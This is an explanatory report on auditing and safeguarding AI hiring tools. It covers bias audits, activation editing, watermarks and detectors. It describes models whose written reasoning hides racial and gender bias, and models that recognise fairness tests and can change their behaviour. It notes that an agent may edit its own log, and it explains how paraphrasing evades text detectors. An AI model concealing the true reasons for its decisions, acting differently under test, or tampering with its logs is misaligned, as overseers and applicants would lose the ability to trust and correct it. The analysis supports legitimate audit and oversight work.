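The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias, in line with the faithfulness experiments described earlier. Karvonen and Marks searched it for keywords and had GPT-4o review it, and neither method found any mention of race or gender. They then examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the applicant's apparent group changed, and again found no mention of race or gender in its reasoning. An employer could have kept every explanation without learning of the bias.

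### Removing the bias inside the model

Karvonen and Marks had more success editing the models' internal activations with a refined version of the method described earlier. They ran the models on a separate set of artificial texts about people from different groups. At each layer, they averaged the activations for each group and used the difference between the averages to find a direction, u, associated with race or gender. They adjusted u for how much each number in the activations normally varies, then scaled it to length 1.

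They then calculated b, the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along u. While the model reads a résumé, the software replaces each list of activations, v, with

v′ = v − (v · u − b)u.

Suppose the average position is 4 for White applicants and 2 for Black applicants, so b is 3. The edit sets every résumé's position to 3 and leaves the rest of the information unchanged. The earlier formula sets the position to zero, which can put the model in a state it is rarely in. With that version, the Gemma-3 models could not give valid answers.

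The edit usually reduced the gaps in the four open models to less than 1 point, and always to less than 2.5. It lowered Mistral Small's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, by 0.1 points and the smaller Gemma-3 model's score by 3.7 points. In settings without bias, it changed the average acceptance rate by at most 1.8 points.

The edit also worked on résumés without names. Instead of names, the researchers added membership of an alumni network at Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black institutions, or at Georgetown or Emory, which are predominantly White. The models favoured applicants from Howard and Morehouse, and the edit greatly reduced this preference. Since the researchers had derived the direction from other texts about race, the models were probably using the college as a sign of race.

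Deleting names would not have solved this problem. Gaebler and colleagues found that removing names, pronouns and other obvious signs of race and gender had little effect on the impact ratios. A simple classifier could still predict both accurately from the remaining text.

An employer that rents a commercial model can't make this edit, but the provider or anyone running an open model could. The experiment covered only Black and White applicants and only men and women, so it didn't measure bias by age or disability, or against other groups.

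### How many applications a test needs

The power of a test is its chance of detecting a difference that really exists. For separate groups of applicants, an auditor can estimate the number needed in each group with

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two pass rates. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power. If a tool passes 50% of one group and 48% of the other, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.4996/0.0004, or about 9,800 applicants per group.

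| Pass rates | Impact ratio | Applicants needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 40% | 0.80 | about 385 |
| 50% and 45% | 0.90 | about 1,560 |
| 50% and 48% | 0.96 | about 9,800 |
| 50% and 49% | 0.98 | about 39,200 |

An impact ratio of 0.96 would satisfy the four-fifths rule, but with a gap of 2 percentage points, 200 fewer of every 10,000 applicants in the disadvantaged group would advance. If the employer's 2,000 applicants in the earlier example were split evenly between two groups, an audit would have only about a 15% chance of detecting the gap.

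A paired test needs fewer cases because it compares each résumé with itself. Only pairs that get different decisions carry information about the gap, and the number of pairs required is roughly

N = 7.85 × (share of pairs with different decisions) / gap².

Gao and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 gave different decisions in 5.8% of pairs. At that rate, about 1,140 pairs would be enough to detect a gap of 2 percentage points.

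Each of the 1,140 pairs should be based on a different résumé. Running one pair 1,140 times would give a precise result for that résumé but very little evidence about others. Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge this weakness in their own study, which used only 12 base applications in each field for more than 40,000 requests.

An auditor who finds no significant gap should also report how large a gap the test could have missed. Vohra and Ravikiran did this when they asked models to rank four candidates. They compared their results with an earlier study of charitable aid, which had found a penalty of 0.067 places for one minority group. With extra data, they could rule out a penalty that large for Black names in hiring, but their tests for lending and triage weren't precise enough to rule it out.

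### The wording of the question and the order of candidates

Gan, Dong and Li (2026), in *BiAxisBias*, asked eight models about 200 stereotypes in five equivalent wordings. In 17.1% of cases, a model's answer changed with the wording. Some of this was randomness, because answers changed in 6.3% of cases when the researchers asked the same question three times, compared with 10.5% when they used three different wordings. When the researchers changed the task, 9 of 28 pairs of models swapped places in the ranking.

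Auditors can reduce this problem by using many wordings. Gan and colleagues simulated audits with the same number of questions and found an average error of 10.63 points with a single template, but 1.75 points when they spread the questions across different conditions. The problem may be smaller for full job applications, since four rewordings only modestly changed the gaps that Gaebler and colleagues measured.

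When models ranked four candidates, the order in which the candidates were listed affected the ranking about as much as race or gender did. Vohra and Ravikiran found that the candidate listed first gained 0.11 places on average. An auditor who always listed the White name first could easily mistake this advantage for racial bias.

The same researchers nearly made a similar mistake. One of their reworded prompts seemed to lower Black applicants' ratings by 0.32 points, but in that part of the experiment the Black names had been assigned by chance to weaker applications. When they compared names on the same applications, the difference was 0.01 points.

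### Names as a substitute for groups

A name is only one sign of someone's race, and it may also suggest their age, class or nationality. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the choice of sign matters. The researchers sent three models 14.8 million requests for advice on health, salaries and the law. The requests indicated that the user was Black or White through a first name, dialect, earlier conversations or an explicit statement.

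The researchers measured how each sign of a user's race changed the models' answers. The same type of sign changed the answers in almost the same way for Black and White users, with a correlation of 0.98. Different types of sign for the same group produced changes with a correlation of only 0.66. The type of sign therefore affected the answers more than the user's race did.

Names produced little average difference between Black and White users, while dialect and explicit statements of race often produced larger differences. In GPT-5.2's legal advice, some indications of race suggested an advantage for Black users and others a disadvantage. An audit based only on names could have missed most of this. The experiment covered requests for advice, so the pattern may differ for job applications.

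### When a good test result doesn't carry over

A model can pass a test and still treat people unequally under slightly different conditions. Gaebler and colleagues first calculated impact ratios for GPT-3.5's ratings of the real applicants. If an employer hired only applicants rated 5, Black and Hispanic applicants did better. If it also accepted those rated 4, White applicants did better, and when the minimum was 3, the groups were nearly equal. The estimates were imprecise, but almost every model in the later version of the study would have raised concerns under the four-fifths rule at some cut-off.

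A test that only compares names with one another can also miss an effect they all share, such as a model lowering every named applicant's score by the same amount. *Fairness Is Not Enough* included résumés with no name in its audit and found that some models gave lower scores whenever a name signalled race or gender, while others gave higher scores.

Training may remove obvious bias but leave subtler associations. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Hofmann and colleagues found that models made racist decisions based on dialect alone. Vohra and Ravikiran summarise that work as showing that models respond more kindly when a prompt states someone's race than when the person's language implies it. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) also cites a study of nine open models in which the prose of résumés still revealed applicants' identity after the obvious details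 had been removed.

### Models that recognise a test

Vohra and Ravikiran showed language models requests containing four job applications, identical except for names from four racial groups, and asked what the requests were for. The models described 89% of them as tests of fairness or bias. When the researchers varied the quality of the applications to disguise the comparison, the figure fell to 2%.

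The question format made a large difference. When a multiple-choice version offered "a test of fairness" as an answer, models chose it for 70% of the disguised requests. But they also chose it for 74% of similar requests that contained no racial comparison, so the 70% figure mostly reflects the options offered.

A model can behave differently when it recognises a test. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) found that models used more gender-neutral pronouns when the prompt drew attention to testing and gender. It is less clear that recognition affected the hiring experiment. The models always ranked identical applications equally, but they also did so when the applications differed only in a hobby. They showed no significant racial gap in the disguised version either, so recognition alone can't explain the lack of bias.

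### Outdated results and limited access

A bias audit covers a particular version of a model, and results can change between versions. In tests by Gao and colleagues, White candidates had a 2.12-point advantage with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, while Black candidates had a 0.61-point advantage with GPT-4o mini. With GPT-5.4 mini, the gap was too small to distinguish from zero. Under New York's Local Law 144, an audit can be up to a year old, so an employer could still be relying on results for a model the vendor has since replaced.

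Outside researchers usually test the underlying model because they can't test the commercial hiring tool. Wilson and Caliskan noted in 2024 that most screening tools were closed to outside review. This gap is serious because vendors often keep their prompts secret, and Karvonen and Marks found that details in the prompt could create bias. Even researchers who pay for access to a model don't fully control it. For example, Vohra and Ravikiran couldn't switch off reasoning in Gemini 3.1 Pro.

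A discrimination lawsuit could force a company to disclose records that it would never give to an independent researcher. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California allowed class-action claims against Workday to proceed. The claimants say that its screening software discriminated against Black, female and older applicants.

### An audit with 1.9 billion data points

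Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026), in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, addressed the problem of wording by testing on a very large scale. They used GPT-5.1 to help write about 1,000 sentence templates for each task, then inserted the names of politicians, countries and companies. Each sentence contained enough information to determine the right answer, so changing the name should have made no difference. They tested 16 models in three languages with four types of prompt.

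For each sentence, the researchers compared a name's score with the average for all names:

bias = (score for this name − average score) / standard deviation of the scores.

Averaged over many sentences, Sweden scored +0.62 and North Korea −1.26. The models also tended to favour left-wing politicians over right-wing ones, and Western companies over those from the Global South. The type of prompt changed the size of these differences slightly but not their direction.

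The researchers also checked whether synthetic sentences give the same results as real ones. For two versions of Llama-3-70B, the correlations between the two sets of results ranged from 0.74 to 0.98. This is good evidence that synthetic tests can be useful, although they had used GPT-5.1 to edit some of the real texts.

The audit is much weaker evidence about hiring, because a model's training data contains a great deal about North Korea but nothing about a fictitious job applicant. The researchers also tested only open models, because commercial ones would have cost too much, and used single sentences with a fixed set of answers. They found that training models to follow instructions reduced the biases but didn't reverse them. This doesn't support the idea that later training reversed racial bias in hiring, though the two kinds of bias may respond differently.

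### Comparing models with people in four languages

Most audits treat zero difference as the ideal and test only in English. *Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines* (Choi, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) compared models with people in English, Korean, Chinese and Japanese. The researchers told six models that they had decided to hire a candidate, gave only the candidate's sex, and collected 1.92 million ratings on a 100-item personality questionnaire.

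Cohen's d measures the difference between women and men by dividing the difference in their average scores by the typical spread of scores. For emotionality, Claude Opus 4.5 had a d of 2.04 in Korean, compared with 0.41 for Korean women and men describing themselves. In English, Claude's d was 1.49, compared with 0.98 for Americans. DeepSeek in Chinese showed almost no difference, with a d of 0.11, compared with 0.65 for people in Hong Kong.

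An English-only audit would have missed how much the results varied by language. Averages could also be misleading. The Japanese model Syn-Pro's average for emotionality in Japanese was close to the human figure only because the model exaggerated some differences and understated others.

The researchers acknowledge problems with comparing the models to people. The models were rating an unknown candidate, while the people were describing themselves. Cohen's d also rises when answers vary less, and repeated answers from one model may vary less than answers from thousands of people. The researchers consider the Korean result robust, partly because all 16 emotionality questions showed a difference in the same direction. But the study measured descriptions of people already hired, so it doesn't show that Claude would reject more women or men.

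### When tests of a model's internal activations fail

In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, Hai and Li (2026) studied audits that examine a model's internal activations. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict something, such as gender, from those activations. On sentence pairs such as "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor", the probes were almost perfect (AUC close to 1). On more realistic text, the AUC was between 0.55 and 0.75, where 0.5 is chance.

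The lower figures don't necessarily mean that the model contains less information about gender. Suppose only 30% of texts contain any clue to gender, and the probe always detects a clue. If an auditor picks one text about a man and one about a woman, the chance that neither contains a clue is 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%. In those cases the probe can only order the pair at random, and is right half the time. Its AUC is therefore at most 0.51 + 0.245, or about 0.76.

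A small sample makes the result harder to interpret. With 50 texts from each group, the AUC of a probe with no predictive power varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.06, so a result of 0.55 could easily be chance. Hai and Li argue that an auditor in this position should report that the test was underpowered instead of calling the model unbiased. Their formulas, which they checked on six open models, estimate how many texts an auditor would need for a clear answer.

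This helps auditors avoid false reassurance, but it requires access to the activations, which commercial providers rarely give. A successful probe shows only that the model has information about gender. The model may use that information only to choose pronouns, not to decide who gets an interview. To find out, an auditor could edit the activations, as Karvonen and Marks did, and see whether the decisions change.

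## Where the safeguards support each other and where they conflict

The table compares the four safeguards, using the cases described so far.

| | Watermark | Explainability record | Fairness-aware algorithm | Bias audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question it answers | Did this system make it? | Why did it come out this way? | Can developers reduce the difference between groups? | How large is the difference? |
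| Who holds the key or the data | The provider | The provider and the deployer | Whoever controls the model or the prompt | The vendor and the employer |
| Reliability in ordinary use | Very good for SynthID pictures, fair for long prose, poor for short text and code | Good for inputs and outputs, poor for causes | Good on the measure it targets, weaker on new requests | Good with large samples, poor for small groups |
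| Reliability against an adversary | Paraphrasing often removes text marks; little public evidence on SynthID pictures | A vendor can disguise a biased model, and an agent may edit its own log | Users can often undo the correction | A vendor can choose a favourable test or auditor |
| Typical false assurance | "There is no mark, so a person made it" | "The reason sounds sensible, so it is the real one" | "The test results are balanced, so the model is fair" | "The ratio is above 0.8, so nobody was treated unfairly" |
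| Who can check it | Anyone for SynthID pictures, approved users for text | People with access to the records | Anyone who can run the model many times | Readers can check the arithmetic but not the data |

### Stored outputs as a log and a detector

A provider that stores its outputs can use them as a log, and also to recognise its own text after someone has paraphrased it. Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, tested the second use. The provider converts each stored output into a list of numbers, yᵢ, that represents its meaning, and does the same for the text under suspicion, y′. The detector flags the text if its closest match is close enough:

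maxᵢ (y′ · yᵢ) / (|y′| |yᵢ|) > T.

An exact copy scores 1, and T is the threshold. The researchers also tried BM25, an older search method that compares words and gives rare ones more weight, and it worked better.

DIPPER, a paraphrasing model, was trained on different English translations of the same novels to attack the detectors. The table shows how many of GPT-2 XL's answers to open questions each detector detected at a 1% false positive rate.

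| Detector | Original answers | After heavy paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|
| Green-list watermark | 100% | 55.8% |
| OpenAI's classifier, since withdrawn | 59.2% | 32.7% |
| DetectGPT, which looks for statistical signs of AI text | 74.9% | 7.6% |
| Search of 3,000 stored answers, with BM25 | 100% | 97.8% |

A database of 3,000 answers is tiny. With 15 million stored texts, the search caught 97.3% of paraphrases in a collection based on books, but only 80.4% in one based on Wikipedia. It had caught 90.0% in the Wikipedia collection with a million texts. A larger database contains more chance matches, so the provider needs a stricter threshold. The method also needs about 50 tokens to work well, and at 20 tokens it caught fewer than a quarter of the paraphrases.

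Repeated paraphrasing reduces detection accuracy further. The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) cites an experiment in which five rounds cut the accuracy of stored-output methods by 75%. It's unclear how many of the paraphrased texts kept their original meaning. Any that didn't arguably should not have matched the stored outputs.

Storage is a manageable obstacle. Krishna and colleagues estimated in 2023 that a month of ChatGPT's output would take up about 5 terabytes, which fits on a portable hard disk. Usage has grown a lot since then, but a large provider could store far more.

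A match can also lead an investigator to the original prompt, the time and the account, if the provider has kept them, which a watermark with one shared key can't do. But the search doesn't distinguish text that the model composed from text that it copied. If a student asks a chatbot to correct the spelling in an essay, nearly the whole essay is stored as output, and a later search will flag it. A watermark detector probably wouldn't flag it, because the chatbot changed too few words. For the same reason, anyone can easily forge a match by asking the chatbot to repeat someone else's text. Storing the prompts as well would expose both problems, but it would reduce privacy further.

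### How audits, fairness methods and logs work together

A developer can use an audit to decide where to apply a fairness method. Suppose an audit of the hiring tool finds an impact ratio of 0.75 for Black applicants. The auditor can't tell from the ratio alone whether the problem is in the summaries, the scores or the mix of applicants. If the employer has kept the résumés, instructions and settings, the auditor can rerun the same applications with different names and check each step separately. If the gap first appears in the summaries, the employer can hide names from the model that summarizes résumés, then repeat the audit. Rerunning applications with different names is a better guide than the model's stated reasons, which can leave out the discrimination.

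The second audit should use different résumés from the ones that guided the correction. A developer who adjusts the tool until it passes a particular test learns little about how it handles other cases. Shen and colleagues' image model, for example, improved much less on captions in other styles than on the kind of prompt it was trained for. An auditor can keep some test cases secret, although this makes the audit harder for others to check.

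### Watermarks and safety training

Developers train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, answer harmless ones and avoid falsehoods. A watermark influences which words the model chooses, and *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (Verma, Phan and Trivedi, 2025) tested whether this interferes with that training. The researchers applied the green list and Gumbel sampling to four open models with up to 8 billion parameters, and later to larger ones.

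On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, all four models gave less truthful answers with either watermark. The green list did more harm. The effects on safety went in both directions:

- Qwen2-7B became more permissive. It refused fewer harmless requests (down 7.0% with the green list and 9.1% with Gumbel sampling) but gave more unsafe answers (up 1.2% and 3.9%).
- Phi-3-Mini became more cautious. It gave fewer unsafe answers, but its refusals of harmless requests, such as how to kill a Python process, rose by 14.2% and 43.5%.

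The green list can cause such changes because the key assigns words to it regardless of meaning. If the list includes the word that would begin a dangerous answer but not the one that would begin a refusal, the model becomes more likely to comply.

The result for Gumbel sampling is harder to explain, because that method leaves the model's output probabilities unchanged when averaged over all keys, as long as no context repeats. Verma and colleagues attribute the result to the loss of randomness, which can lead the model to a different answer. An unlucky key or repeated phrases could also have contributed.

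Their remedy is to generate several watermarked answers and have a reward model, a separate program that scores answers for quality and safety, pick the best. If the scores follow a bell curve, the gain over a single unmarked answer is at least

C√(log n) − ε,

where n is the number of answers, ε is the loss caused by the watermark, and C depends on how much the scores vary. On average, the best of two answers is about 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of four is about 1.03 above it. If the watermark costs 0.3 standard deviations, two answers are enough to make up for it.

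In the experiments, two to four answers largely restored truthfulness and safety. The share of marked texts that the detector missed rose by at most 1.5 percentage points. But false-positive rates in that test were 4% to 10%, so it is weak evidence of how a detector set to a 1% rate would perform.

The comparison also favours the watermark, because an unmarked model would improve too if it could choose the best of four answers. The provider therefore uses extra computing to hide the loss. Gumbel sampling needs a further change, because with a fixed key it gives the same answer every time. The researchers added some ordinary randomness, which removed the method's guarantee of an unchanged average.

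Safety tests can overstate the harm from watermarking. *Measuring Watermarking under Jailbreaking* (Han, Moon and colleagues, 2026) tested six watermarks on four models with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Automatic judges recorded more successful attacks when a watermark was on, especially one that biases the probabilities. But the answers were often no more useful to someone with a harmful goal, according to human judges and a stricter measure. This is a reason for caution about small increases in unsafe answers, although it doesn't explain the lower truthfulness scores.

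### Watermarks and medical reasoning

A watermark can damage a model's explanation without changing its final answer. *Marking the Wrong Symptoms* (Rieff, Staab and colleagues, 2026) tested five watermarks on medical exam questions, using 11 language models and seven models that also read images. Gemini 3 Flash checked the reasoning for errors, and a physician reviewed 650 of the texts. The two agreed well on invented medical terms but less well on real terms used wrongly.

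The researchers set each watermark strong enough to catch 99% of watermarked answers with a 1% false positive rate. At that strength, SynthID-Text lowered Phi-4-14B's accuracy by only 3.2 percentage points, but the share of its answers that were correct but contained flawed reasoning rose from 11.4% to 26.3%. Watermarked texts in the study mentioned "plutonium channels" instead of potassium channels and a drug called "Pentaprazole" instead of pantoprazole. A patient probably wouldn't catch these errors, though a doctor might.

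The watermark's strength matters a great deal. The table shows accuracy on 2,000 questions from US medical licensing exams. Google uses two candidates per match in Gemini, and the stronger settings use more.

| Model | Accuracy without a mark | Accuracy with two candidates | Marks found | Accuracy at the strongest setting reported | Marks found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 68.2% | 69.5% | 91.1% | 68.8% | 100% |
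| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.8% | 71.7% | 85.9% | 48.4% | 100% |
| Phi-4-14B | 81.5% | 81.2% | 48.4% | 79.3% | 99.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 91.0% | 89.8% | 38.3% | 90.3% | 93.4% |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | 73.8% | 75.9% | 22.9% | 59.2% | 93.3% |
| UltraMedical-70B | 86.6% | 87.0% | 67.4% | 63.1% | 99.2% |

With two candidates, accuracy barely changed, but the detector missed more than half of the marked answers from three of the six models. With stronger settings, the detector found far more marks, but three models lost between 14 and 25 percentage points of accuracy. Similarly, confident errors in Phi-4's reasoning stayed at about 14% while the detector found between 48% and 84% of marks, then rose to 25% when it found 99%.

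Rieff and colleagues found that marking only the final answer can preserve most of the accuracy of a model that reasons before answering. They compared this with marking the whole output, using the green list for both. At the strongest setting, marking everything made the outputs of four models 36% to 69% longer, partly because the models repeatedly revisited points they had already settled. Qwen-3.5-27B's accuracy fell from 94.6% to 77.1%. With only the final answer marked, its accuracy was 94.1%, and the detector still found 98.8% of the marks.

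A watermark in a model's written reasoning can also make that reasoning a worse explainability record. Leaving the reasoning unmarked protects its quality, but then a watermark detector can't help show that the model wrote it. A signed log would be a better way to show that.

### Watermarks and facts in the source

Summaries have a different problem, because the source already contains the correct facts. *Invisible Ink, Visible Lies* gave models a Wikipedia passage and asked for facts from it, with and without a watermark, 1,000 times for each condition. It then counted the errors the watermark introduced and subtracted the errors it corrected. The table shows the net loss of accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B, in percentage points, at three detection rates.

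| Watermark | 50% of marks found | 90% found | 98% found | 90% found, with both remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 2.1 | 12.9 | 22.3 | 0.9 |
| SWEET | 2.3 | 15.0 | 23.1 | 1.0 |
| Gumbel sampling | 0.6 | 3.7 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| SynthID-style | 0.5 | 2.7 | 4.8 | 0.4 |

In one example, a patient's lowest night-time glucose level was 78 in the source but "around 73" in the watermarked answer. The watermark can cause such errors directly, by making the wrong number more likely, or indirectly, by changing earlier words. Changing "meeting" to "session", for example, is harmless in itself, but it alters the text that the model continues from, and the researchers found that models then attended less to the facts in the source.

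The first remedy leaves names, dates and numbers from the source unmarked, and the second increases the model's attention to them. The researchers strengthened the watermark elsewhere to keep the detection rate the same. These remedies should suit résumé summaries, where the software can take the list of facts from the résumé. They would be harder to use when a model answers without a source document.

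### Do the deployed watermarks cause this harm?

The largest losses came from settings that Google doesn't use in Gemini. Gemini's two-candidate setting did little damage in the medical tests, and the trial with Gemini users found no drop in ratings. The effect on Claude's output is less clear. Anthropic says its method has no practical effect on quality or content, and CMOtech UK reports that the company's internal tests found no effect on quality, creativity or readability. But Every's *Claude's Text Watermarking, Explained* (2026) notes that Anthropic has not published its exact production settings.

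None of the experiments on safety, medicine or facts tested Gemini or Claude. Larger models may be less affected, but size alone doesn't guarantee this. Llama-3.1-70B kept nearly all its accuracy in the medical tests, while two medical models of the same size did not.

Weak settings also carry some risk. DipMark, another watermark that preserves the average over keys, significantly increased the share of Phi-4's correct answers that had flawed reasoning. A provider could check for this by comparing marked and unmarked answers to the same factual questions.

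The EU's Code of Practice sets no minimum detection rate, so providers can keep their watermarks weak. If regulators later demanded 99% detection on short texts, they could push providers towards the settings that reduced accuracy the most. A regulator that sets a detection target should also limit the loss of accuracy.

### One key for every applicant

A text watermark could also interfere with a bias audit. Suppose the hiring tool always ends with "Score out of ten:" and a number. It gives a résumé a 7 with a probability of 55% under a White name and 45% under a Black name, and otherwise gives it a 6. Without a watermark, the average scores differ by 0.1.

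With SynthID-Text, the four tokens before the score are the same for every applicant, so a given key always assigns the same g-values to 6 and the same g-values to 7. Each round of the tournament therefore moves both résumés' probabilities of getting a 7 in the same direction, and after 30 rounds those probabilities are usually close to 0 or 1. With about nine keys in ten, both résumés will usually get the same score and the gap will almost disappear. With the rest, the White-named résumé will usually get a 7 and the other a 6.

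The average gap over all keys is still 0.1, as the method guarantees. But the provider uses one key, so everyone gets the result of a single draw. Running the same résumé 100 times wouldn't reveal this, because all 100 runs would use the same g-values.

This result comes from a calculation rather than an experiment on a real hiring tool. Desyatirikov's tests on Claude suggest the effect can be large, if the patterns in those tests came from the watermark. An auditor could reduce the effect by varying the words before the score. Providers could avoid it by leaving scores unmarked, which would barely affect detection because one number is far too short for a detector.

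The timing of an audit matters too. Anthropic has been adding watermarks to models it released before August 2026, so an audit from before the change tested a slightly different system, even if the model's name is the same.

### Detection in different languages

A detector that works in English may work less well in other languages. Phan and colleagues list reliability across languages as a requirement for large-scale use, and Nemecek and colleagues want companies to publish results for each language.

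One likely cause is that software splits words in many languages into more tokens than English words, and once the model has written the first token of a word, the rest may be nearly certain. If the two candidates differed at half the steps in English but only a quarter of the steps in another language, the chance of catching a 200-token passage in the earlier one-round example would fall from about 89% to about 28%. The passage would also contain fewer words, so the Code's 200-token limit covers shorter texts in that language.

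False positive rates may also vary by language. The Bayesian detector calibrated on web pages failed on Python code, and a detector could similarly fail on a language missing from its calibration sample. A provider can test for this by running the detector on human writing in each language, without changing the watermark.

Even a detector that works equally well in every language would affect second-language writers most, such as the applicant whose cover letter was translated from Portuguese. According to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026), Anthropic warned that proofreading or formatting alone may also trigger the detector.

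### Privacy against auditability

An auditor would ideally have every prompt, every output, and each applicant's race, sex, age and disability status, but an applicant may reasonably want the employer to delete all of this.

EU law limits how long companies can keep personal data, but also requires them to keep some logs. Under Article 5 of the GDPR, companies may collect only the personal data they need for a stated purpose, and may keep it only as long as that purpose requires. Articles 19 and 26 of the AI Act require providers and deployers of high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, sets a different period. These duties start in December 2027 for hiring tools. An employer will then break the rules if it deletes everything after a week, but will still need a reason to keep a full log for years.

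Article 9 of the GDPR generally prohibits the use of data on race, ethnic origin, health or sexual orientation, with exceptions such as explicit consent. Consent is a weak basis in hiring, because applicants may fear that refusing will count against them. Article 9 does not list sex or age, so an employer can more easily measure gaps between men and women or between age groups.

Article 10(5) of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data to find and correct bias, but only if this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic data, would not do. The provider must limit access to the data, delete it once the bias is corrected, and not pass it to other parties. The ban on sharing protects the people the data describes, but makes it difficult for an independent auditor to repeat the provider's calculations.

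US rules put more weight on keeping records. The federal regulation 29 CFR 1602.14 requires private employers to keep job applications for at least a year. New York's audits depend on data about race and sex, and gaps in that data made many published ratios uncertain.

Publishing totals instead of individual records doesn't always protect applicants' privacy. If a table shows that the only Native Hawaiian applicant didn't pass, anyone who knows that person applied also knows their result. Paired tests avoid this because they use fictional applicants, but they can't show how the tool treated real ones. An auditor could instead examine the records on the company's premises and take away only the findings, much as METR's investigators worked inside OpenAI.

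Stored outputs raise the same concern on a larger scale. Krishna and colleagues warn that even a yes-or-no search reveals something about other people's conversations. Someone who suspected a colleague had asked a chatbot about an illness could submit likely sentences and look for a match. The researchers suggest limiting the service to trusted users such as teachers, capping the number of searches, and removing private details from the stored text. Teachers could also search only the days when students were working on an assignment, which would expose fewer conversations and produce fewer chance matches.

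### Openness against security

A public detector lets accused people check the result, but it also lets attackers test whether their changes evade detection. In one of Krishna and colleagues' experiments, the green-list detector caught 57.2% of texts after a single heavy paraphrase. If an attacker tried five paraphrases and the results were independent, the chance that at least one would escape would be 1 − 0.572⁵, or about 94%. The true figure is probably lower, because some texts are harder to disguise than others.

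The usual defense is to limit access to the detector. A provider can cap queries, verify users, and watch for users who keep submitting small variations of one text. The stored-output detector has an advantage because an attacker can't build a copy of it without the database.

Because of these limits, an auditor without the key has to rely on the provider's interface or its word, which Phan and colleagues call a "trust bottleneck". They describe two ways around it. The first is a watermark that anyone can verify without the secret used to create it, though in tests by Ng and colleagues, every kind of edit removed one such mark. The second is a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets the provider show a calculation was correct without revealing the secret numbers in it. A student could use such a proof to confirm that the university received the detector's true result, but not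 to learn how often the detector accuses people wrongly.

Explanations and audits involve a similar trade-off. A vendor that knows exactly how an auditor will test its tool can prepare for the test, as the researchers who fooled LIME did. But applicants can't challenge an audit without knowing how it was done. An auditor could publish the method and the results while keeping the next set of test résumés secret.

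Much of what companies withhold about text watermarks would do little to help attackers. Google has already published the SynthID-Text code, and the system's security is supposed to depend on keeping the key secret. Publishing false-positive rates by language, length and type of text would give a student or job applicant some evidence against a wrong accusation without revealing that key.

### Who runs the checks

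The party under scrutiny usually runs the safeguard and reports the results. Companies that watermark their chatbots' text, such as Anthropic and Google, hold the keys and decide who may use the detectors. An employer keeps the logs that a rejected applicant would need, and in New York it chooses and pays its own auditor. A developer that corrects a model's bias often also chooses how to measure success. Some dependence on these parties is hard to avoid because they have the best access, but they also have the most to lose from a bad result.

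Independent evidence is easiest to get when outsiders don't need permission. Anyone can verify the signature on a file's Content Credentials or send paired résumés to a publicly available model. Researchers can also test published watermarks on open models but, as Rieff and colleagues point out, they usually can't add one to a closed model. The companies with the most widely used chatbots are therefore best placed to measure how their own watermarks affect medical advice.

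A second inspection can change the result considerably, as it did when New York's Comptroller rechecked the city's enforcement of its audit law. The Comptroller could do this because it had legal authority to examine the agency's work. A rejected applicant has no comparable power over an employer, and a student has none over the company that runs the detector.
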